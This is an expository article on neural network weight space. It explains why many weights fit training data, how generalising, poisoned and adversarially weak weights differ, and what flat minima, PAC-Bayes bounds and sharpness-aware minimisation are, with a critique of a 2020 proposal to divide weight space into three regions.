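# What distinguishes neural network weights that fit the training data, generalise, or are adversarially weak

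## Weights, training fit, generalisation and adversarial weakness defined

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, the training data. For a network of ordinary size, very many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but only some generalise, meaning that they also give right answers on new data of the same kind. Some of those that generalise are still adversarially weak, meaning that they fail when someone slightly alters an input to deceive them. Why training so often finds weights that generalise is a long-standing question in the theory of deep learning. Researchers have looked for the answer in the training procedure and in the geometry of the space of weights (flat regions, large volumes or rare dense clusters). They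 have also asked whether that geometry reveals adversarial weakness.

### Networks, loss and fit

A neural network is a function f(w, x), where x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and w is the list of all N weights, including the biases, which are constants that the units add to their sums. The N numbers in w are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space called *weight space*, so each trained network is one point in that space.

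The training data consist of d pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its correct answer, or label. A loss ℓ measures how far an output lies from the label, for instance by the squared difference. The training loss is its average over the examples:

L(w) = (1/d) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Gradient descent starts from random weights and lowers L in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction, from w to w − η∇L(w). The small number η sets the length of the step. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

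Classifiers are usually judged by their error, the share of inputs they label wrongly. *Training error* is measured on the training data, and *test error* on unseen data from the same source. *Fitting weights*, or *solutions*, have zero or nearly zero training error. They *generalise* if their test error is also low, and are called a *bad minimum* if it is high. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) observe that practitioners seldom meet bad minima, "even though they exist in the landscape", which a theory of generalisation has to explain.

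### Why so many weights fit

Under squared loss, a network with N weights has zero loss on a training example when its weights w satisfy the equation f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ. Each equation ordinarily removes one dimension from the space of possible weights, as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface, so d examples should leave N − d dimensions. Cooper (2018) proved this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for networks with more weights than examples and a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum). The zero-loss set, which contains all the weights that fit every example, is then a smooth surface of dimension N − d, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. If the network has b outputs, each example supplies b equations and the dimension falls to N − bd (*The critical locus of overparameterized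 neural networks*, 2020). For example, a network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, would have a zero-loss set of 500,000 dimensions.

The theorem allows the set to be empty. Cooper shows that it is not empty for networks whose last hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has at least as many units as there are examples, given an activation function that is zero up to some point and rises afterwards. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then sorts them. It assigns each example a unit with a threshold just below it, so that the unit outputs zero for all earlier examples. The outgoing weights can then be set in order, each fitting its own example without changing the output for earlier ones.

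This argument does not require the labels to be correct. A wide enough network can fit the d real examples together with k further inputs with wrong labels. Bad minima therefore exist, and they form a set of N − d − k dimensions. Fitting the same k inputs with their correct labels also gives a set of N − d − k dimensions. The dimension count explains why weights that fit the training data are plentiful, but it does not distinguish the good ones from the bad ones.

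Classification constrains the weights less than squared loss does, because an output only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. Each example therefore imposes an inequality, and the weights that fit the training data typically fill a solid region instead of a thin surface. The *volume* of this region is the share of weight space it takes up under a stated distribution, usually the one from which the random starting weights are drawn. When weights can only be +1 or −1, measuring volume means counting the weight settings that fit.

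### A worked example with three weights

The perceptron, the simplest network, has no hidden layer and outputs the sign of a weighted sum. In this example it has three inputs and computes f(w, x) = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). Every weight and input coordinate is either +1 or −1, so weight space consists of the eight corners of a cube. The true rule, which supplies the labels, is the perceptron with weights (1, 1, 1). Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, describes such arrangements as teacher-student scenarios, in which one network labels the data from which another learns. Flipping the sign of all three input coordinates reverses the output of every such perceptron, including the teacher. An input and its negative therefore carry the same information, which reduces the eight possible inputs to four.

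The first training pattern is (1, 1, 1), with label +1. A weight vector fits it if at least two of its weights are +1, which is true of four of the eight: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The second pattern is (1, 1, −1), whose label is also +1, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The weight vectors (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) both give −1 on it, so only (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) fit both patterns.

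| Input | Use | True label | Sum and output for weights (1, 1, 1) | Sum and output for weights (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | training | +1 | 3, so +1 | 1, so +1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | training | +1 | 1, so +1 | 3, so +1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | unseen | +1 | 1, so +1 | −1, so −1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | unseen | +1 | 1, so +1 | −1, so −1 |

Both weight vectors have zero training error, but (1, 1, 1) is right on every unseen pattern and (1, 1, −1) is wrong on every one. They take up equal volume, one corner each, so drawing weights at random until they fit the data is equally likely to produce either, and takes four draws on average.

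No score that uses only the training data and treats +1 and −1 alike can separate the two solutions either. Reversing the sign of the third coordinate in both inputs and weights leaves the training set unchanged but swaps the solutions. They must therefore score equally on flatness, local volume and margin, which is how far a correct output is from changing to a wrong one. The table shows the margins as sums of 3 and 1 in one column and 1 and 3 in the other. In a case this small, only more data or a prior preference can decide between the solutions. Adding either of the unseen patterns to the training set with its correct label would rule out (1, 1, −1). Larger networks and richer data need not have this symmetry, so the geometry of weight space may be informative there.

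### Four meanings of "adversarial"

Weights can be adversarial in at least four senses, and results about one do not carry over to the others without further argument.

Weights may be *weak to adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them although their correct labels stay the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a fast way to make them, which is to add δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ) to the input. This moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss ℓ. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes add up to a shift of εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. Networks with similarly low test error can differ greatly in adversarial weakness. One network in the paper misread about 1 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits and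 89.4 per cent of digits altered in this way, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. A network of the same kind trained with altered digits included misread 17.9 per cent of them, and its error on ordinary digits was slightly lower than the first network's.

A *poisoned* network is one deliberately trained to fit its training data while doing badly on other data. In the three-weight example, an opponent could add the pattern (1, −1, 1) with the false label −1. Only the weights (1, 1, −1) fit all three patterns, and they still have zero error on the two correctly labelled ones. "Poisoning" also commonly means tampering with the training data, which can produce adversarial weakness as a by-product. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) treats mislabelled points as a separate source of adversarial weakness, because a classifier that fits a false label exactly is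 wrong at that point, and an attacker can move nearby ordinary inputs onto it.

A *backdoored* network behaves normally except when a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture. Its test error on clean data can be as low as that of a network without a backdoor, so an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor.

Finally, an opponent may *shift the weights in a harmful direction*. The opponent leaves x unchanged and adds a small vector v to w, chosen to raise the loss L(w + v) as much as possible within a limit on the length of v. This applies the method of Goodfellow and colleagues to w instead of x. The measured harm depends on which data are used. In the three-weight example, changing the third weight from 1 to −1 ruins performance on unseen patterns but leaves the training error at zero.

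Weakness to adversarial examples depends partly on which outputs are correct, and the weights do not determine that. They determine only the network's output for each input, and a small change to an input may also change the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of this weakness in use. One compares the network's output on the changed input with its output on the original input, another with the true label of the original input, and the third with the true label of the changed input.

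In the perceptron example, the perfect weights (1, 1, 1) give an output of +1 on the input (1, 1, −1). Flipping the middle coordinate, the smallest possible change, produces (1, −1, −1), whose true label is −1, and the output correctly changes to −1. Comparing this new output with the earlier output or the original label would wrongly count the perfect network as fooled, so it should be compared with the true label of the changed input. With the bad weights (1, 1, −1), the output stays at +1 after the same flip, which is now wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of failure in image classifiers, where a small change alters the class that people see but not the network's output.

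*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial change relative to a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. The network must agree with the reference on the original input, and the change must alter the network's answer but not the reference's. Diochnos and colleagues show that the competing definitions of an adversarial change coincide when the network is right on the original input and no small change alters the true label. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) assumes that images and voice recordings meet this condition on labels. They do so only if the changes are small enough. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that people assigned them to a new class, using changes within the range that some classifiers provably ignore. Measuring adversarial weakness therefore requires a reference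 label and a limit on the size of the change. Measuring test error also requires correct labels for data outside the training set. A harmful shift in the weights can be measured with only a loss, which can be computed from the training data.

### Different weights, same function

In a network with hidden layers, points far apart in weight space can compute exactly the same function. Consider one hidden layer of n units with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1:

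f(w, x) = s + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Unit i has incoming weights uᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and s is the output bias. Swapping two units along with all their weights and biases does not change the function, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. The n units can be ordered in n! ways. Reversing the signs of uᵢ, bᵢ and aᵢ together also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This can be done independently for each unit, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. The same function therefore has n! × 2ⁿ settings of the weights and biases, which is 8 for two units, 48 for three, and about 3.7 billion for ten.

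Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only copies as long as no unit is redundant, as Farrugia-Roberts recounts in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if it repeats another unit up to sign. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) show in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that under the same condition no two copies coincide, so the count is exact. Exchanging two units could leave the weights unchanged only if the units were identical.

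If two units in a network are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount gives a line of equivalent points, all computing the same function. Farrugia-Roberts proved that when a network has redundant units, its equivalent points form a single connected set, and that seven straight segments are enough to join any two of them if at least half the units are redundant. Random weights almost never contain exact redundancy, but trained weights are not random, and training may well lead towards it.

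The activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), has a continuous symmetry. For any α > 0, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the network's function. For K hidden layers of M units each, *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) finds that every point in weight space lies on a KM-dimensional surface along which the function stays constant, and that there are (M!)ᴷ such surfaces once permutations are included. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list similar continuous symmetries in the attention layers of transformers, the design behind current language models. They add that ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries, so their symmetries cannot be counted as simply as those of tanh networks. Multiplying all the weights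 of a perceptron with unrestricted weights by a positive number does not change the sign of any output, so weights with equal outputs form cones, which one proposal for dividing up weight space uses.

Distances between weights can be very misleading if they ignore these symmetries. Reversing the signs of every unit in the tanh network above, with s at zero, turns w into −w. The function is identical, but the new point is as far from w as any weights of the same length can be. Pittorino and colleagues therefore rescale each hidden unit to a standard length and align the units of two networks by permutation before comparing them. Comparing the activity of hidden units instead of their weights does not avoid the problem. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, constructed ReLU networks with spare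 units that compute exactly the same function, yet whose internal patterns of similarity between inputs are almost uncorrelated.

Discrete and continuous symmetries affect volumes differently. The usual starting distributions are the same for every hidden unit in a layer and symmetric between positive and negative weights. Every function computed by a tanh network without redundant units therefore has the same number of equally likely copies, and this number cancels when comparing the total volume of generalising weights with that of bad minima. It does not cancel in an estimate made around a single point, because that estimate misses the other copies.

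Rescaling a ReLU unit by α multiplies the volume of a small region of weight space by α to the power p − q, where p counts the unit's incoming weights and bias and q counts its outgoing weights. If p = 11, q = 1 and α = 2, the volume grows 1,024-fold while the functions in the region stay the same. Raw volume has no fixed meaning for these networks, so any claim about volume needs a specified distribution. Rescaling also changes sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights move a short way.

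## The proposal to divide weight space into three regions

Since weights can fit, generalise or be adversarially weak, it is tempting to draw a map of weight space with a separate region for each property. Musunuru, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Weight Space for Different Learning Models*, proposed such a map in a short conference paper. They begin with patterns, meaning all possible inputs, and divide them into four kinds for a given network. Training patterns are those in the training data, and generalised patterns are those that the network classifies correctly without having trained on them. Adversarial patterns are slightly altered images that mislead the network but not a person. Irrelevant patterns are all other combinations of pixels, such as a completely black image among handwritten digits. This gives the sum

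all patterns = training + generalised + adversarial + irrelevant

They then divide the weights to match. An "exact cone" corresponds to the training patterns and a "generalized cone" to the generalised patterns. The rest of weight space corresponds to the adversarial and irrelevant patterns together:

all weights = exact + generalised + remainder

The proposal treats weight space as a sphere on which the generalised region surrounds the exact one, and relates the regions to the height of the training loss. Weights very near a minimum are exact, those somewhat further out but still closer to the minimum than to the maximum are generalised, and all others belong to the remainder. It also suggests that the maxima may be related to adversarial weakness, but leaves that relation and a mathematical proof to future work.

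Training loss does not separate weights into these three regions. In the three-weight perceptron above, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both fit the training data, but only the first generalises. Weights with very high training loss get ordinary inputs wrong even without an attack. Adversarial weakness is puzzling because it occurs at low loss, as in the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues.

### Cones of equal output

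Musunuru and colleagues take their cones from Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1992 paper *The Munificence of High Dimensionality*. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Hecht-Nielsen's cones follow from the swaps and sign reversals that leave a tanh network's function unchanged. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units computes a₁ tanh(u₁x) + a₂ tanh(u₂x). Sign reversals can make u₁ and u₂ non-negative, and a swap can put the larger one first, so the region u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ 0 contains weights for every function the network can compute. This region is a cone because multiplying all the weights by a positive number preserves the inequalities. The other seven arrangements of order and signs give copies of this cone.

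Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, derived equations for such minimal regions in tanh networks. They also showed that all the copies of a best weight vector lie on one sphere, because swaps and sign reversals do not change a vector's length. A single cone takes up a tiny fraction of weight space.

These cones cannot separate good weights from bad ones. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that the cones are identical and that each contains weights for every function the network can compute. Every cone therefore contains the same proportions of fitting weights, bad minima and adversarially weak weights, so an exact region and a generalised region would each have to include parts of every cone.

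The perceptron's cones, which come from rescaling the weights, do distinguish one function from another, as the proposal requires. But they do not carry over to tanh networks, because doubling all the weights in a tanh network generally changes its outputs.

To support their cones, Musunuru and colleagues gave the weights of a layer a particular order at the start of training and found that the order persisted throughout, whichever order they chose. They conclude that a weight vector does not change its cone during training. This can apply only to Hecht-Nielsen's cones, not to the exact, generalised and remaining regions. Random starting weights normally neither fit nor generalise, so they begin in the remaining region, and training would never succeed if they had to stay there.

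Even for those cones, the claim holds only under certain conditions. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Two identical units receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Gradient flow also has a unique path backwards in time, so two units that start out different cannot become identical in finite time. If each unit has a single weight, two units would have to become equal before they could change order, so their order never changes.

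Units with two or more weights can change order without ever being equal. For example, if one unit moves from (0, 1) to (2, 1) while another stays at (1, 0), the order of their first weights reverses. Reed and Marks write that pure gradient descent stays in its starting cone, but the argument guarantees this only for units with one weight. The hidden units of an image classifier can have hundreds of weights, so if their order persists, it may only be because the weights moved little.

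Real training also takes steps of finite length. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves that one step multiplies the distance between two units by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK, where η is the step length and K, for gradient descent, is the largest curvature of the loss. Distinct units can therefore merge only if η is at least 1/K, and once merged they cannot separate. This result limits how units merge and split, but it does not determine the order in which they do so or whether the trained network generalises.

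### Associative memory and adversarial inputs

Musunuru and colleagues also compare ordinary classifiers with associative memory, a kind of network that recalls a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The classic design is the Hopfield network, whose N units each take the value +1 or −1. Its energy is

E(x) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The Hebbian rule stores a pattern ξ by setting Wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ/N, and adds up these terms if there are several patterns. Recall then flips units one at a time whenever a flip lowers the energy. Suppose a network of three units stores (1, 1, 1), so that every Wᵢⱼ is 1/3. The stored pattern has energy −3/2, while the damaged pattern (1, 1, −1) has energy −1/6. Flipping the third unit back to +1 lowers the energy and restores the pattern. Musunuru and colleagues start from the Hebbian weights and correct them repeatedly. They flip random units of each stored pattern to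 check that it has lower energy than its neighbours.

They made 40 adversarial images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to fool a dense (fully connected) network, then tested the memory on them. They report that the number misclassified "was 0.7", but the unit is unclear. A count from one run would be a whole number. A share of 0.7 would be 28 of the 40 images, which would contradict their conclusion that the memory resists attack, and 0.7% would be about a quarter of one image. The figure could be an average count over several runs, but they mention no repeated runs. They also don't give the memory's error rate on unaltered digits.

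The images were also made to attack a different network. Musunuru and colleagues argue that most attacks fail on their associative memory because its training does not use gradients. But the method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, regardless of how the weights were found, and an attacker who cannot compute this gradient can use a substitute network. Musunuru and colleagues expect attacks built against a mixture of networks, including associative memories, to work more widely.

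Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, had already run a much larger test. The ordinary Hopfield energy uses the square of the overlap between the input and each stored memory, while a dense associative memory uses a higher power, n. The abstract of Musunuru and colleagues also uses the term "Dense Associative Memory", but their energy is the ordinary one, with n = 2. Krotov and Hopfield used gradients to train four versions, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, to classify MNIST digits. The versions had similar error rates on the ordinary test images, between 1.44 and 1.80 per cent. For each version, they then altered all 10,000 test images by following the gradient towards the network's second-choice label until the image had just crossed the decision boundary.

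The version with n = 30 correctly classified 97 per cent of the images made against n = 2 and n = 3. Each version misclassified about 99 per cent of the images made against itself, but the procedure guarantees this because it places no limit on the size of the change. The images made against n = 2 and n = 3 looked like the original digit with speckled noise, whereas those made against n = 30 looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might also misread. Many of the n = 30 images would not count as adversarial examples, since the correct label is no longer clear. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) likewise describes the resistance at high n as resistance to transferred examples only.

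Krotov and Hopfield relate the difference to what the networks store. At low n each memory holds a feature that several digits share, and at high n most memories hold a prototype of a single digit. The quadratic case, n = 2, was among the vulnerable ones, so their results do not support the idea that associative memory in general resists attack.

Later theory gives a reason for the difference. In a teacher-student model, Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, let a student recover a hidden pattern from many noisy examples of it. The attacker replaces a fraction ε of the student's starting pattern with entries from one example. For interactions of order p, and at the noise level they simulated, the student still recovers the hidden pattern if

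ε^(p−1) < α(1 − ε)^(p−1)

where α measures the number of examples. The left side is the pull of the single example and the right side is the pull of all the examples towards the hidden pattern. With p = 4, the student tolerates replacement of up to half the entries at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 8. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula. This is the feature regime, where a single example barely resembles the hidden pattern and can lead the student astray. In the prototype regime each example closely resembles the hidden pattern, so being drawn to one does no harm.

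Other work confirms that robustness varies with the design of the memory. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, derives the share of units that an adversary can flip in each round of updates without preventing recall. When the memory stores few patterns, the guaranteed share is about 1/(2n). This share falls as n rises, so it cannot explain the resistance at n = 30, though Gaikwad calls the bound conservative. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026), in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, stored 100 photographs in three kinds of memory and attacked them with adversarial images made using a substitute network. Under one standard attack, the mean squared error of the recalled images was 0.125 for a modern Hopfield network, a descendant of the dense memories, and 0.006 for their own design. They did not measure how well the memories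 classified images.

### Overlapping sets instead of separate regions

The larger difficulty is that sorting the patterns for one network does not sort the weights of all networks. A single weight vector determines the network's answer to every pattern, so the division of patterns depends on the weights. With weights (1, 1, 1), the perceptron in the worked example has two training patterns and two generalised ones. With weights (1, 1, −1), it has the same two training patterns but no generalised ones.

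If "exact" means right on both training patterns, then (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) are the exact vectors among the eight possible weight vectors. If "generalised" means right on both unseen patterns, the generalised vectors are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). The other five are neither. The proposed sum gives 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 instead of 8 because it counts (1, 1, 1) twice. Placing that vector only in the exact region would correct the total, but it would leave the generalised region with only (−1, −1, 1), which is wrong on both training patterns.

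Adversarial weakness also overlaps with the other properties, since even networks built to resist attack can generalise and still be weak to many small changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they classified 82 to 94 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 27 to 64 per cent under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the current standard tool.

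The idea works better with three measurements of each weight vector w: its training error, its test error, and its error under attack, which is the share of test inputs that some change of size at most ε turns into a mistake. Each measurement, with a threshold τ for what counts as low, defines a set:

- F, the fitting weights, with training error at most τ
- G, the generalising weights, with test error at most τ
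- R, the robust weights, with error under attack at most τ

An attacker may also leave an input unchanged, so error under attack is never lower than test error on the same inputs. R therefore lies inside G, and it can only shrink as ε grows. F can overlap with both. Weights that fit and generalise but are adversarially weak belong to F and G but not to R. In the perceptron example, where an attacker may flip one coordinate of an unseen pattern, the measurements are:

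| Weights | Training error | Test error | Error under attack | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | F, G and R |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0% | 100% | 100% | F only |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 100% | 0% | 100% | G only |

The proposal is right that fitting the training data, generalising and resisting attack are different achievements, and that many separate points in weight space compute the same function. Its division of patterns is also usable for a single network if it adds a place for ordinary digits that the network misreads, which currently fall among the irrelevant patterns by default. Musunuru and colleagues also recognise that only human judgement can separate adversarial patterns from irrelevant ones. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so even if each pixel is only black or white there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, far too many for people to label. Any measurement of error under attack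 therefore has to rely on a sample of inputs.

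## The view that generalising weights lie in flat regions

Training loss is close to zero at both generalising weights and bad minima, but the shape of the loss around them might distinguish the two. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed training networks to find a "large connected region in weight-space where the error remains approximately constant". They argued that networks in such regions are simple, and that simple networks overfit less.

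### Measures of sharpness

A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show how sharpness works. It has an incoming weight b, an outgoing weight a and no biases, and its training data consist of one example with input 1 and label 1. For positive b its output on that example is ab, so half the squared error is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small move v raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. One common measure of sharpness is the trace of H, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and another is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. A third is the worst rise in loss within a radius ρ, which for small ρ depends on λ_max:

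max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w) ≈ ½λ_max ρ²

The trace describes the average case. If v is random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, the mean rise in loss is about ½σ² tr(H). The trace and λ_max can rank minima differently. A minimum with one eigenvalue of 50 and 99 of zero has a smaller trace than one with 100 eigenvalues of 1, but its λ_max is 50 times larger.

On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The trace and λ_max are therefore both a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1).

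### Fewer bits for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw a box around the weights. Its half-width Δwᵢ is how far weight i can move before the outputs on the training inputs change by more than a set tolerance. To describe a weight, they repeatedly halve the interval of values it may take, writing one bit each time to record which half contains the weight. They stop once the whole remaining interval lies within Δwᵢ of the weight. If a weight lies between −8 and 8, a half-width of 1 requires at most 4 bits and a half-width of 1/64 at most 10. Up to a constant, the total for all the weights is −Σ log₂ Δwᵢ bits, so a larger box means a shorter description.

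A counting argument connects short descriptions to low test error. There are 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits. A network with test error above e fits d random examples with probability at most (1 − e)ᵈ, so the chance that any such network with a k-bit description fits them all is at most 2ᵏ(1 − e)ᵈ. If a network with a 100-bit description fits 1,000 examples, its test error is below about 7 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. With a 500-bit description, the limit rises to about 30 per cent. The argument requires that the code used to describe networks be chosen before anyone sees the data.

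Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that adds the description length to the training error. They tested it on 200 noisy points in a plane, a task where the lowest possible error is 9.27 per cent. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten networks trained with the new method exceeded it by at most 0.25. The method effectively switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units.

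### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turns tolerance to noise into a bound on test error. It applies to a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q. The choice of Q may depend on the training data, but a second distribution P, the prior, must not. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of d training examples:

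mean test loss ≤ mean training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√d/δ)) / 2d]

To apply this to trained weights w, let Q be w plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and let P be the same noise around zero. The divergence is then ‖w‖²/2σ², and the right-hand side becomes approximately

L(w) + ½σ² tr(H) + √[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2√d/δ)) / 2d]

More noise increases the second term and reduces the third. At a flat minimum the second term grows slowly, so σ can be large. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and ‖w‖² is 100. If the training loss hardly rises at σ = 0.1, the third term is about 0.22. If the loss stays low only up to σ = 0.01, the third term is about 2.2, and the bound is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. Searching for the best σ barely loosens the bound. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) allows for a search over almost 20,000 values by adding about 10 to the numerator, which is small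 compared with the divergence of 5,000 at σ = 0.1.

The bound depends on the length (norm) of the weight vector as well as on sharpness. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation but that sharpness and norm together can. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite, 2017) shows that optimising the bound directly gives informative limits for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples, though the limits apply to randomised versions of the networks, not to the originals. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to networks that must work with noisy weights. Training with more noise than the network will later encounter can give a tighter bound, because the norm term can shrink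 by more than the training loss rises.

### Small batches and sharpness-aware minimisation

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea of flat minima back to prominence. Keskar and colleagues trained six image and speech classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data. Both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, but large batches gave test accuracies that were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower. They measured the sharpness of each solution by searching a small box around it for the highest loss. The large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper, although the loss rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of directions. They suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

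Comparing batch sizes turned out to be a poor test of this explanation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) aimed to close the generalisation gap between small and large batches by training for longer, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that the gap came from too few weight updates and disappeared when the number of updates was adjusted. Sharpness and poor generalisation occurred together in these experiments, but either could have resulted from stopping training too soon.

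Reducing sharpness on purpose is a more direct test. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound in which the test loss is at most the worst training loss within radius ρ, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Their method, SAM, minimises that worst loss together with a simple penalty on ‖w‖². Finding the exact worst point would be too slow, so each update approximates it:

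1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Return to w and take the downhill step w − ηg′.

The effect appears in the one-unit network when SAM starts at (2, 0.6), where ab is 1.2, with ρ and η both 0.1. The gradient is (0.12, 0.40), so the uphill move leads to about (2.03, 0.70). The gradient there is about (0.29, 0.83), and the SAM step ends at (1.97, 0.52). An ordinary gradient step would end at (1.99, 0.56). The flattest minimum is (1, 1), where a² − b² is zero. The SAM step lowers a² − b² from 3.64 to 3.62, whereas the ordinary step leaves it almost unchanged. Repeated SAM steps therefore drift along the valley towards its flattest part.

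SAM computes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data and used its best result for comparison. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the test error of one standard network from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it cut another network's error from 20.3 to 18.4 per cent. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, λ_max at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

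The bound does not fully explain this success. It contains sharpness measured on the whole training set, but sharpness measured on small groups of examples predicted generalisation better, and SAM worked better when each uphill move used only a small group. SAM protects against shifts in the weights, which does not necessarily protect against altered inputs.

Ordinary training may favour flat regions too. On a parabola of curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps diverge if λ exceeds 2/η. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that gradient descent on the full training set raises the largest curvature, λ_max, to about this limit, while the noise of small batches usually keeps it lower. Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found that temporary instabilities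 steer training towards flatter regions as the directions of strongest curvature rotate, according to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* (2026).

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that rescaling a ReLU unit changes a network's sharpness without changing its function. In the one-unit network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. The trace a² + b² is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

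The worst loss within a radius also changes when the weights are rescaled. The weights (0.01, 100) compute the same function as (1, 1), but a move of length 0.01 from them can set a to zero. The network then outputs zero for every input, and the loss rises to ½. From (1, 1), a move of that length raises the loss by only about 0.0001. Description length can change as well, because rescaling changes volumes in weight space.

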